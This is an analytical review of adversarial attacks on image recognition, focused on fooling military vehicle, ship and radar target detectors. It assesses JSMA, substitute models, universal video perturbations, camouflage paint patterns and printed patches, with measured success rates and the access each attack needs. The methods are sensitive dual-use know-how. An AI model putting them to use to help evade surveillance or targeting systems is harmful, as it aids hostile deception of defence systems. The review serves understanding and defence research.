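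Podder and Ghosh also ran JSMA on their small digit networks. It cut accuracy to 7.5%, compared with 10% after FGSM, and the standard image-quality scores were similar for both. Those scores average over the whole picture, so they are a poor guide to whether a person would notice a few white dots. The average loss differed more. It was 3.08 after FGSM and 0.975 after JSMA, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 5% and 38% for the correct label. The loss was probably lower after JSMA because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong label is only slightly more probable than the correct one. A rule that discards uncertain answers might therefore catch more JSMA examples than FGSM examples.

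The clearest practical difference is that JSMA takes far more computing than FGSM's single step. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), a tool for displaying attacks on digits, reports that JSMA could take more than two-thirds of a second for one picture, which was too slow for its interactive display. An attacker altering live video at 25 frames per second would have 0.04 seconds per frame. Hardware has improved since, but the method also scales badly.

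*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes JSMA's slowness to the Jacobian. That is only part of the explanation, since the rule uses just two numbers per pixel, which two backward passes can supply. The search through pairs grows much faster with image size. A digit of 784 values has about 307,000 pairs, while a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has about 36 billion, and the search starts again in every round. *SparseFool* (2018) left JSMA out of its ImageNet tests because of its "huge computational cost". *Adversarial-Playground* offered a faster version that searches only a shortlist of promising pixels. The shortlist could be as small as 15% of the pixels without reducing the success rate, but that still leaves hundreds of millions of pairs in a large photograph.

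### Later sparse attacks

Sparse attacks keep the L0 norm small, and most of those published after JSMA avoid its search through pairs of pixels. Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction from JSMA, starting with an attack that may change any pixel, then repeatedly finding the pixels that contributed least and permanently restoring them. They described the result as the first published attack to reach a chosen wrong label on ImageNet. SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and looks for a short route across it that changes few pixels. On small pictures, its sparsest perturbations were either invisible or limited to a single pixel that people could easily ignore.

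Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, swaps pixels at random without using gradients and keeps a swap only if the network's answer gets worse. Sparse-PGD adapts the repeated gradient steps of PGD to a fixed number of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in 2026, combines the two approaches in an attack called GRS, which uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try swapping and then runs the network to check whether the swap helped. The table shows the share of images that models still classified correctly after GRS. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted. This is an easier task than the targeted misclassification JSMA was designed for.

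| Model | Pixels in the image | Pixels changed | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five models trained against L∞ attacks | 1,024 | 20 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two models trained against sparse attacks | 1,024 | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50,176 | 50 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, the most resistant of four models trained against L∞ attacks | 50,176 | 50 | 26.4% |

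Fifty pixels are 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, far less than the 4% JSMA needed on digits. The table also suggests that robustness to small changes across all pixels gives limited protection against large changes to a few.

The same paper helps explain why JSMA changes more pixels than it needs to, although it did not test JSMA. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but a sparse attack may move a pixel across its whole range. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is practically no relationship. JSMA ranks pixels by this kind of prediction and never checks whether a change helped. When the researchers removed that check from GRS, the share of images that survived the attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

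Sparse attacks are also harder to train against. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that the loss varies more abruptly under an L0 limit than under the other usual limits. One-step attacks then choose poor pixel positions, and training on the examples they produce can suddenly stop working. Detecting sparse perturbations may be easier. A statistical test from *USAD* (2026) detected Sparse-PGD perturbations of 10 to 100 pixels almost perfectly in nearly all settings.

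### Radio signals, tracks and other data

Modulation classifiers identify how a radio signal carries information, usually from two streams of numbers that describe the wave over time. *Conformal Shield* (2024) measures a perturbation by its power relative to the signal's power. A power limit is in effect an L2 limit, so the attacker does better to spread the change in proportion to the gradient than to alter only a few values. Work in this field therefore tends to use PGD-type attacks, as *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) does to test a defence. A sparse attack would suit an opponent who can transmit only in short bursts.

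JSMA suits ship-track data better than FGSM does. A model of ship traffic might take a vessel's speed, course, distance from the shipping lane, length and transponder status. A captain can change the speed but not the length. FGSM would shift all of these values by ε, including the length, and would turn a yes-or-no entry into a fraction. With JSMA, the attacker can limit the search to the inputs they control and see which one or two matter most. But JSMA treats the inputs as independent, even though a ship that changes speed also changes its later positions.

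Research on network intrusion detectors has met the same problem. Altered traffic must still follow the network's rules and still carry out the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that many studies alter the list of traffic features and assume that real traffic could produce the altered list. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier study that used JSMA. However, *NetDiffuser* (2026) reports that one team built constraints on realistic traffic into a modified JSMA and found that they did not make models much more robust.

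Researchers still use JSMA to test models on such data. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) lists it among the standard attacks on intrusion detectors, alongside FGSM and black-box methods. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applied it to sensor and actuator readings from a water-treatment test plant. JSMA is also limited outside image recognition because many models there are not neural networks. For example, an attacker cannot run it directly on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful derivatives.

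## How much accuracy is lost on military targets, and what must the attacker know?

FGSM and JSMA both need the weights of the model they attack. An opponent will rarely have the weights of a military detector, so it matters how well an attack works when the attacker has to guess them. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured this on a deliberately simple model in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the US research organisation RAND.

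### Five levels of knowledge

The RAND team trained a small neural network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with FGSM five times, giving the attacker different information each time. In one case, the attacker had the network's weights and computed the altered pictures on the network itself. In the other four, the attacker trained a separate network, computed the pictures on that, and relied on them to fool the original network too.

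| What the attacker has | Points of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself, with every weight | 65 | 8% |
| Its training data and its architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Its training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

A network's architecture is the type, number and size of its layers. In the last row, the attacker gathered different training pictures and guessed the wrong architecture, but the target network's accuracy was still only slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing.

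Full knowledge therefore added only ten points to the uninformed attack. The training data alone added two, and the architecture alone added three. Gaps that small may be due to chance, since RAND reports no repeated runs. The experiment only weakly supports RAND's advice that armed forces should protect weights and training data first.

Testing on CIFAR-10 probably also overstates how well an uninformed attacker would do. The team suspected that the dataset is so uniform that any network trained for the task will resemble the target. When they heavily blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. An opponent's training data would differ much more from the target's if it showed the wrong vehicles, or the right ones from the ground instead of the air.

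The report does not state ε, the perturbation size, so readers cannot tell whether the changes to the images were visible. The target model has 64 hidden layers in the main text but three in an endnote, which makes the attacker's wrong guess about the architecture hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues offered the figures as an illustration and recommended that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it uses.

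### Substitute models

A substitute model is a network that an attacker trains to stand in for the target. RAND's uninformed attacker had to collect and label a whole training set for it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) had already shown how to avoid most of that work by using the target's own outputs as labels. The attacker in that paper can send the target any input and see the label it returns, but knows nothing else about the target.

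The attacker starts with a few typical inputs (100 were enough for handwritten digits), has the target label them, and trains a substitute on the labels. A substitute trained on random noise learned nothing, so the attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to choose more informative inputs. The Jacobian, which JSMA also uses, measures how strongly each output responds to each input value. The attacker shifts a copy of each existing input slightly in the direction that changes the score for its label most, which explores regions where the target's answer is likely to change. The target labels the copies, which doubles the set, and the attacker retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Starting from 100 inputs, the attacker has 6,400 labelled inputs after six rounds and can compute FGSM examples on the substitute.

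The researchers tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted online, so they never saw its design. It was 94.97% accurate. One substitute, started from 150 digits in a standard test set, reached 81% accuracy. Another, started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67%. MetaMind's classifier still misread 84.24% of the examples computed on the first substitute and 78.72% of those computed on the second. In similar attacks, models hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples, respectively.

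A substitute model can evidently classify poorly and still be a good basis for an attack, as long as its boundaries between classes lie roughly where the target's do. The paper found that the gradients of the two models were correlated, which fits the idea that networks trained for the same task learn the same fragile features.

The headline rates, though, required a large perturbation of ε = 0.3, about 76 of the 256 brightness levels. At that size, a person can still read the digit but would see that something was wrong with the picture. Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the substitute's architecture has limited impact. The choice may still matter to an attacker, because the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and the best substitute was a copy of the target's own design. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016),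 found that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could serve as substitutes for every kind of model it studied except decision trees.

Querying a military target is the hard part, because an opponent cannot send thousands of pictures to a drone in flight and see how it labels them. The method becomes realistic if the opponent captures the equipment or if the armed force built its detector on a model that anyone can download.

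### One faint pattern for every vehicle

The experiments so far used small pictures with one object each. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, attacked a detector on military video in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used public footage of a Soviet tank, six other Soviet military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle for about a minute, so the camera recorded it from all sides, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. One set of videos came from an ordinary camera by day, and two came from a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat, by day and by night.

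The team retrained YOLOv3, a well-known fast detector, on this footage. Its scores before the attack are probably too high, since its training frames seem to have come from the same videos as the test frames.

Like PGD, the attack changes the picture in small signed steps, within a budget of 8/255. Its target is an empty list of boxes, so each step pushes the detector towards reporting nothing. The team also computed a single perturbation over many frames, whereas FGSM computes a new one for each picture. They call it a patch, although it covers the whole frame. Once computed, this universal perturbation can be added to live video with almost no further computing, and the attacker does not need to know what the camera is looking at.

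The team first computed a perturbation from daytime infrared footage at 1,500 metres only and applied it at all the other distances.

| Distance | mAP@0.5 without the perturbation | mAP@0.5 with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
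| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The largest percentage losses are the least informative, because they come from 4,500 metres, where the detector missed nearly everything even without the attack. The paper's abstract gives a median loss above 95% in this test, but the median of the values in the table is 90%.

Random noise with the same budget left the mean mAP unchanged at 0.55, while the computed perturbation lowered it to 0.07. When the team shuffled the perturbation's values into random positions, the mean fell only to 0.46, so most of the effect came from how the values were arranged.

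A second perturbation, computed from footage of only two vehicles, also worked on the seven others, cutting mean mAP from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared. The team repeated this with the other two sets of video and got somewhat weaker results. Mean mAP fell from 0.63 to 0.08 in infrared at night and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. In visible light the detector still scored 0.41 on one armoured personnel carrier, which would be enough to give a tracker some usable detections.

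mAP can mislead, since it may fall even when the detector finds as many vehicles as before. At a budget of 4/255, mAP dropped from 0.59 to 0.39, but recall was 72%, compared with 70% without an attack. Recall was 14% at 5/255, 37% at 6/255 and 4% at 8/255. A stronger perturbation should not do worse than a weaker one, so chance in computing each perturbation probably plays a part, and single figures from this study are approximate.

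The attack failed when the team moved a perturbation from one set of video to another. The table gives the mean loss of mAP.

| Perturbation computed on | Applied to infrared, day | Applied to infrared, night | Applied to visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Van Lier and colleagues attribute this to the change of camera. However, each set of video also had its own detector, so every transfer changed both the model and the images, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Either way, an attacker who computed a perturbation for the wrong system would have hidden few vehicles, even though the detectors had the same design and were trained by the same team with the same settings. RAND's uninformed attacker did much better on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 result is weak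 evidence about faint perturbations on video.

The team chose 8/255 by eye and did not test whether operators notice the change, though they conceded that trained operators might. They also noted that the footage contains no rain or haze, and that the attack does not affect detectors that spot movement without a neural network.

### Frigates that pass for civilian ships

A ship's owner controls its paint, and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has studied whether the right pattern could make a classifier mistake a frigate for a civilian vessel. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) tested this digitally in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*. They marked an area on each of 500 photographs of frigates and trained a second neural network, a generator, to fill that area with a pattern that would make a fixed classifier label the ship civilian.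 To imitate paint, they blurred the edges of the area and made the pattern slightly transparent. The attack was not limited to small pixel changes, and the resulting bold stripes are easy to see.

The classifiers were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, of several depths. Some were trained on 3,600 photographs to tell frigates from cruise ships, and others on 93,000 to tell military from civilian ships. The team first pasted pieces of cruise ships or a checkerboard into the marked area, but every classifier still recognised the frigates.

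The computed patterns worked well only on the classifier that the generator had trained against. The pattern computed on the smallest frigate-or-cruise-ship network fooled that network on five of six test pictures. A deeper network trained on the same photographs misclassified one of the six, and networks trained on the larger collection misclassified none. A pattern computed on the military-or-civilian network fooled a frigate-or-cruise-ship network on one of six pictures. One network failed more often than the team could explain, and they described the transfer results as "somewhat inconclusive".

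The researchers then trained one generator against four networks, with the milder goal of pushing each network's confidence in "military" below 25%. Each network classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military. With six pictures, a single frigate changes a success rate by 17 percentage points. A pattern that works against several models could help an attacker who does not know which one is in use, but the researchers tested this one only on the four networks they had trained against. The study therefore shows that such patterns exist for a known classifier, but not whether they would work on an unknown one.

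### Radar images

Most research on attacking SAR recognition uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues at RAND note that neural networks classify these images with more than 99% accuracy. Each image shows one vehicle, already cropped and centred, so this accuracy is less impressive than it seems. Zhang and colleagues also report that researchers had successfully attacked MSTAR classifiers by 2022, but only by altering the finished images, not the radar echoes used to form them.

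The usual definition of a faint perturbation does not suit radar images well. Few people can tell one vehicle from another in these images, which also contain a grainy noise called speckle. A small change is therefore easy to miss, but a perturbation spread across the whole frame may look wrong to a trained analyst. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that existing attacks often need visible distortion to work well. Their method warps the image slightly, moving parts of it instead of brightening or darkening them, and uses different limits for the vehicle and the ground around it. They report that it significantly degrades leading recognition networks and is harder to see than earlier attacks. They add that these networks rely too much on the background, which could also cause errors without an attacker, for instance when a familiar vehicle appears on unfamiliar terrain.

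Transfer is also a problem with radar. *SAIPAS* (2025) reviews methods that disturb the patterns a network detects in its middle layers, because different networks have more in common there than in their final scores. Some of these methods first suppress the speckle, so that the attack acts on the vehicle rather than the noise. The review also notes that attacks may transfer less well when the substitute and target networks were trained on different data. Real radar images of the targets on an opponent's list are scarce, so an attacker may have to train the substitute on simulated images and then adapt it to real ones.

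### Results on current detectors

YOLOv3 dates from 2018. The oldest model that Liezenga and colleagues compared was YOLOv5, and the detectors that did best were mostly a different type, built on transformers. Van Lier and colleagues said they did not know how well their perturbation would work against better detectors.

A transformer detector divides the picture into small regions and calculates how much to draw on every other region, or on a few selected points, when interpreting each one. These weightings, called attention, let the network use context, such as the track marks behind a half-hidden vehicle. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks them directly. For regions that contain objects, its perturbation pushes the attention towards a useless pattern, such as equal weight everywhere, without taking the detector's output into account. The attack used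 the same budget as TNO, 8/255, with ten steps, but computed a separate perturbation for each picture. The test pictures were 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard civilian collection. The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95 in per cent.

| Detector | Unaltered pictures | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Attack on attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 1.44 |
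| DINO with the EVA network, over a billion weights | 62.1 | not given | 12.2 | 11.56 |

The first two rows give the best of four versions of the attack, while the largest model was tested against only one. It kept more of its accuracy than the others but still lost 81%, so its size and higher starting score gave it only limited protection.

The results above are white-box. When Jayasundara and colleagues computed the perturbations on DETR-R50 and applied them to a small version of DINO, its score fell from 49.2 to 12.19. When they swapped the two models, DETR-R50 fell from 42.1 to 12.35. These losses are still heavy, and might be enough for an attacker who knew only that the target was a transformer detector. Perturbations computed on other kinds of model reduced accuracy less. Several older methods with twice the budget lowered DINO-Swin-L's score from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7.

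The success of visible patterns also depends on the type of detector. *AdvSerial* (2026) computed patterns on one pedestrian detector and tested them on others. Patterns made on one YOLO model succeeded up to 87% of the time on another YOLO model, 16% to 62% of the time on a transformer detector, and only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then labels them. Patterns made on the transformer detector succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target may do better by computing the pattern on a transformer. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that perturbations transferred between detectors built on similar image networks, but the number of objects each detector then reported varied considerably.

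Classifiers have the same weakness across designs. *Vision Transformers* (2025) digitally tested patterns designed for convolutional detectors, the older type that includes YOLOv3, on transformer classifiers. The patterns succeeded between 40% and 99.97% of the time depending on the classifier, and 65% of the time on one of the most recent. An attacker would learn very little about any particular system from the average, because the range is so wide.

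*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors on COCO pictures with natural noise and patterns that had not been computed for detectors. Together, the patterns and noise lowered YOLOv8 from 36.69 to 15.87 mAP and YOLOv11 from 45.66 to 25.54. Much of the damage may come from the noise. For Faster R-CNN, the pattern alone lowered mAP from 36.88 to 33.62, and adding noise lowered it by another thirteen points. The paper did not test noise alone.

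An attacker who prepares for two cameras can fool a detector that combines them, even though TNO's attacks, prepared for one camera, transferred poorly to another. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacked detectors that take a visible and an infrared image of the same scene together, using drone pictures of vehicles. These detectors rely on objects appearing in the same place in both images, and the attack exploits that reliance. A pattern computed on a two-camera version of YOLOv8 succeeded 89% of the time against that detector, 91% against a second and 59% against a third.

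The 2026 white-box results are as severe as TNO's, so newer designs cannot be assumed to have removed the weakness. But how much accuracy a current military detector would lose is still unknown. TNO measured its 78% to 100% losses on YOLOv3, an older model, using one collection of videos. Jayasundara and colleagues did not test RT-DETR or D-FINE, the transformer detectors that Liezenga and colleagues ran on military scenes. They also attacked civilian photographs, in which many objects are large and clear. A vehicle at four kilometres covers far fewer pixels, which might make it easier to hide or might leave the attacker fewer pixels to alter.

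### What access the attack needs

In a digital attack, the attacker needs access to the model to compute the perturbation, then to the camera or its image stream to insert it. Van Lier and colleagues list ways to get the model: an insider in a partner organisation, interception while several parties train a model together, theft over a network, or taking apart captured equipment. They suggest that an intruder might reach the camera or image stream through a software update, a supplier or a maintenance visit. Military systems have encryption, access controls and physical protection, and the TNO team rates the probability of a successful white-box attack as generally low and the consequences as potentially severe.

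RAND's researchers left digital delivery out of their scenario because an opponent who can alter pixels inside the computer network is "also in a position to launch more-destructive attacks". Such an intruder could shut the system down, replay old video, or delete the boxes after the detector draws them. The last of these requires no knowledge of the neural network.

This objection is strong but does not cover every case. Someone who has tampered with a camera before delivery may control the images but nothing after them. A faint perturbation is also less likely to raise suspicion than a dead screen or a replayed video, and could go unnoticed for as long as operators rely on the detector to alert them. The TNO attack is easier to notice because it suppresses every object, and somebody is likely to ask why a detector that normally reports cars and people suddenly reports none. Van Lier and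 colleagues suggest an attack that hides only chosen types of object as a next step, but did not attempt it.

The digital experiments still give a useful upper limit on the accuracy loss that an opponent without access to the system could cause, because the attacker in those experiments controls every pixel, whereas a painted vehicle covers only a few of the image's pixels.

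## Do the attacks still work on real objects outdoors?

TNO altered video that a camera had already recorded. A printed or painted pattern has to be recorded by the camera first, and it loses detail and colour in the recording.

### What the camera keeps of a pattern

Distance matters most, because each pixel covers more of the scene from farther away, and detail finer than a pixel is blended before it reaches the network. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) computed a decal 2 metres wide with 256 coloured cells along each side. At the height they assumed, each pixel of the drone's camera covered 5.6 cm of ground, so the decal filled about 36 by 36 pixels and each pixel blended about 50 cells. The vehicle's outline is much coarser than the pattern, so a detector can still find the vehicle when the pattern is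 lost.

Viewing the pattern at an angle also shortens it. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof appears half as long in one direction, and from 70 degrees about a third as long. Sun, shade and haze change the pattern's colours and contrast.

Printing changes the colours too. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the colours they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1, and the printed colours were 46% less vivid on average. The camera's software then adjusts exposure and colour, sharpens edges and compresses the video, in ways that vary between cameras. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cite research on person detectors that found the choice of camera strongly affected whether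 a pattern kept working.

### Patches, and averaging over many views

An adversarial patch is a visible printed or painted pattern that an attacker computes to mislead a model. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with stickers that fooled image classifiers, and others soon extended it to object detectors. A patch is easier to see than an attack that changes each pixel by at most ε, but it is also stronger, because the attacker limits the patch's area and can use any colours inside it.

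A patch computed for a single photograph usually fails in the next one, because the vehicle has turned or the light has changed. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by averaging over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation. In the notation used for FGSM, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that maximises

the average, over simulated views t, of J(θ, t(x, δ), y)

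Here t puts the pattern into the picture x and then rotates, shrinks, darkens or blurs it at random. Suppose that brightening one spot raises the loss by 0.3 when the vehicle points north and lowers it by 0.3 when the vehicle points east. The average effect is zero, so the method leaves that spot unchanged. It keeps a broad dark area that raises the loss by only 0.1 but does so in nearly every view. Athalye's team used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle.

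A pattern meant to work on many vehicles and from many heights is weaker in any one view. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated aerial pictures, using a network that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel. An attack succeeded if the predicted outline no longer matched the vehicle well enough. Patterns made separately for each picture succeeded on all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle and height succeeded on 58%, or 42% when restricted to a printable design. The single-picture patterns in unrestricted colours made the network miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 6.5% for the general pattern. A general pattern therefore hides little more than the part of the vehicle it covers. Dramatic demonstrations often use a pattern computed for the picture shown, so they are a poor guide to how well a pattern painted on a vehicle would work.

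### RAND's drone and the Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND, whose 2022 experiment on attackers' knowledge appears above, also tested printed patches in aerial video. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 ft (about 120 m). They attached one or more patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the video, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors and used view averaging to make one patch tolerate changes of scale.

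In the digital test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models. The printed versions stopped working above about 100 ft (30 m), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even below that height, they often failed to hide the target. In RAND's examples from 100 ft, the detectors found two objects where there was one Jeep, which would still alert an operator.

RAND's digital and physical tests are not cleanly comparable, because the digital test used the pictures that had trained the detectors and the physical test used new footage from a different landscape. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even with no patch present. The report gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so the 100 ft limit is an observation from video, not a measurement of detection rate against distance.

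RAND concluded from the Jeep that patches would plausibly have to be at least as big as football fields to work at the distances from which large surveillance aircraft operate, up to 250 km in its comparison, and that a moving vehicle therefore could not carry one. The first conclusion relies too much on distance alone. Whether a pattern survives depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and an aircraft with a long lens may resolve as much detail from far away as a small drone does from 100 m. A better camera gives the network more detail of the pattern, but also more detail of the vehicle.

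### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND added an argument that does not depend on distance. Even if a patch on a moving vehicle works 99% of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The team considered this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow the vehicle. The argument assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, a condition given in an endnote.

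That condition is unrealistic. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The following table shows how much this matters if a drone watches the vehicle for 20 seconds. In every row, the patch works in 99% of frames over the long run.

| How long an error or a success lasts | Independent looks in 20 seconds | Chance of at least one detection |
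|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 600 | 99.8% |
| One second | 20 | 18% |
| Ten seconds | 2 | 2% |

Shrestha and colleagues provide some direct evidence of correlation between frames. They photographed model cars with and without a printed decal from seven camera positions and measured how far the detector's confidence fell. At six positions it fell by about 0.01 or less on average, but at the seventh it fell by 0.15. Because the effect depended on the viewpoint, a drone hovering at the seventh position would have recorded much the same result in frame after frame.

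Independent errors also have a drawback for the defender. Many trackers report a new object only after several boxes close together, because a single box may be a false alarm. If a tracker required three boxes within five frames, a patch that failed independently in 1% of frames would satisfy the rule in about one group of five frames in 100,000. The software would instead have to link single boxes seconds apart, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers an average of 33 metres between them. Correlated errors expose the vehicle less often but for longer. A patch that fails for a full second produces 30 boxes in a row, which is enough to satisfy the rule.

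The 3.3-second figure is therefore an average based on a false assumption, so it is not a reliable estimate of how long a vehicle can stay hidden. RAND's broader point about video still holds, because patches outdoors have success rates far below 99%. At a success rate of 70%, the vehicle would be exposed in nine of every 30 frames. The argument does not apply to single images, such as a satellite photograph, where the detector may have only one chance to detect the vehicle.

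### Printed patterns on three cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, got better results from the air than RAND did a year later. They retrained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars and computed attack patterns with full knowledge of the model. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Three cars carried the patterns on poster-sized sheets on their roofs. In the street, the team also tried strips on the ground around a car, which an attacker could lay out before driving the car into place.

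The table shows the detector's average score for each parked car as a share of its score without a pattern. The score is YOLOv3's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object, so a lower share means a stronger attack.

| Car and light | Roof sheet, street, 40 m | Strips around the car, street, 40 m | Roof sheet, car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | 25% | 43% | 51% |
| White, sun | 29% | 75% | 75% |
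| Blue, shade | not tested | not tested | 21% |

The roof sheets also worked on moving cars in the street, leaving 29% to 34% of the detector's score. At least for a known detector at 40 metres, this contradicts RAND's claim that a moving vehicle cannot usefully carry a patch on its roof. It also shows that 100 ft is not a fixed limit.

A detector can still report a car after an attack lowers its score. Unaltered cars in the paper's sample pictures from the car park scored above 0.9. If the white car started at about 0.9, keeping 75% of its score would leave it at about 0.68, still above the usual detection threshold of 0.5. The detector would have missed the blue car, but that car's score was already visibly lower before the attack. Both the grey and the white car kept more of their scores in the car park than in the street, probably in part because the camera was higher, although the camera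 and the pattern also changed. The team had also computed each pattern on earlier pictures of the same location, an advantage that an opponent on the move would lack.

Du and colleagues did not test a sheet of random colours on a car outdoors, so their results don't show how much of the outdoor effect came from the computed patterns. Some of it presumably came from covering part of the car, which makes it look less like a car. In their digital tests, random colours on the roof lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the computed patterns.

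Woo and Lee repeated the digital part in 2026, again with YOLOv3 and a side street, and the same problem is clearer in their results. A computed roof patch lowered mAP from 56.22% to 5.98%, and a random patch in the same place lowered it to 20.01%. About 36 of the 50 points lost therefore came from covering the roof at all, which does not fit the paper's claim that the computed patterns caused most of the drop. The claim is sounder for the strips around the car. Random strips lowered mAP to 27.28% and computed ones to 7.46%, so the computed pattern added about 20 points to a loss of 29.

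Woo and Lee's paper reports the same outdoor results as Du and colleagues. All eleven scores and the total frame counts are identical, and the caption of the results table cites the earlier paper. Treating the two papers as independent outdoor tests would therefore count one test twice. Shrestha and colleagues do something similar when they cite Woo and Lee and a study led by RAND's Gavin Hartnett as two independent signs that patches lose strength outdoors.

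Both teams also added simulated rain, snow and fog to the views they averaged over, and both concluded that it did not help. Woo and Lee's figures are mixed. Adding weather made the roof patch reduce individual scores by less (54% instead of 73%), but it also gave the detector a lower mAP (4.10% instead of 5.98%), which means a stronger attack by that measure. Neither team tested the weather-trained patterns outdoors, where they might matter most.

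### Decals that a real printer can produce

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful recent test of height and angle, although nearly all of it was in a simulated city. They computed their decals on seven virtual vehicles and tested them on three others, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 pictures. Each decal was 2 metres across, used only printable colours and had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. The table gives the share of vehicles that the decals hid from the pixel-by-pixel network whose weights the team had used to compute them, with the camera almost directly overhead. It counts only vehicles that the network had outlined correctly without a decal.

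| Height of the camera | Share hidden |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

These figures confirm RAND's finding that patches depend heavily on scale, and they show how success changes with height, where RAND gave only a rough limit. The steep fall near 30 metres is close to RAND's 100 ft, but this is partly coincidence, since a larger decal or a sharper camera would change the height at which it occurs. Success also depended on the viewing angle. Averaged over all heights, it fell from 29% within 10 degrees of the vertical to 4% between 40 and 50 degrees and to zero beyond 60. Each height band contains only 55 to 68 pictures of three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the downward trend is clear.

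The decal had little effect on object detectors. Across four of them, it hid 3% to 7% of vehicles, while a plain, unoptimised decal of the same size hid 1% to 5%. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, even on the detector whose weights the team had. Much of the difference from Woo and Lee's near-total losses probably arises because the decal had to be printable, look ordinary and work on vehicles not used to compute it. In a matched comparison with smaller decals, all the realism requirements together cut success against the pixel-by-pixel network from 4.2% to 0.1%.

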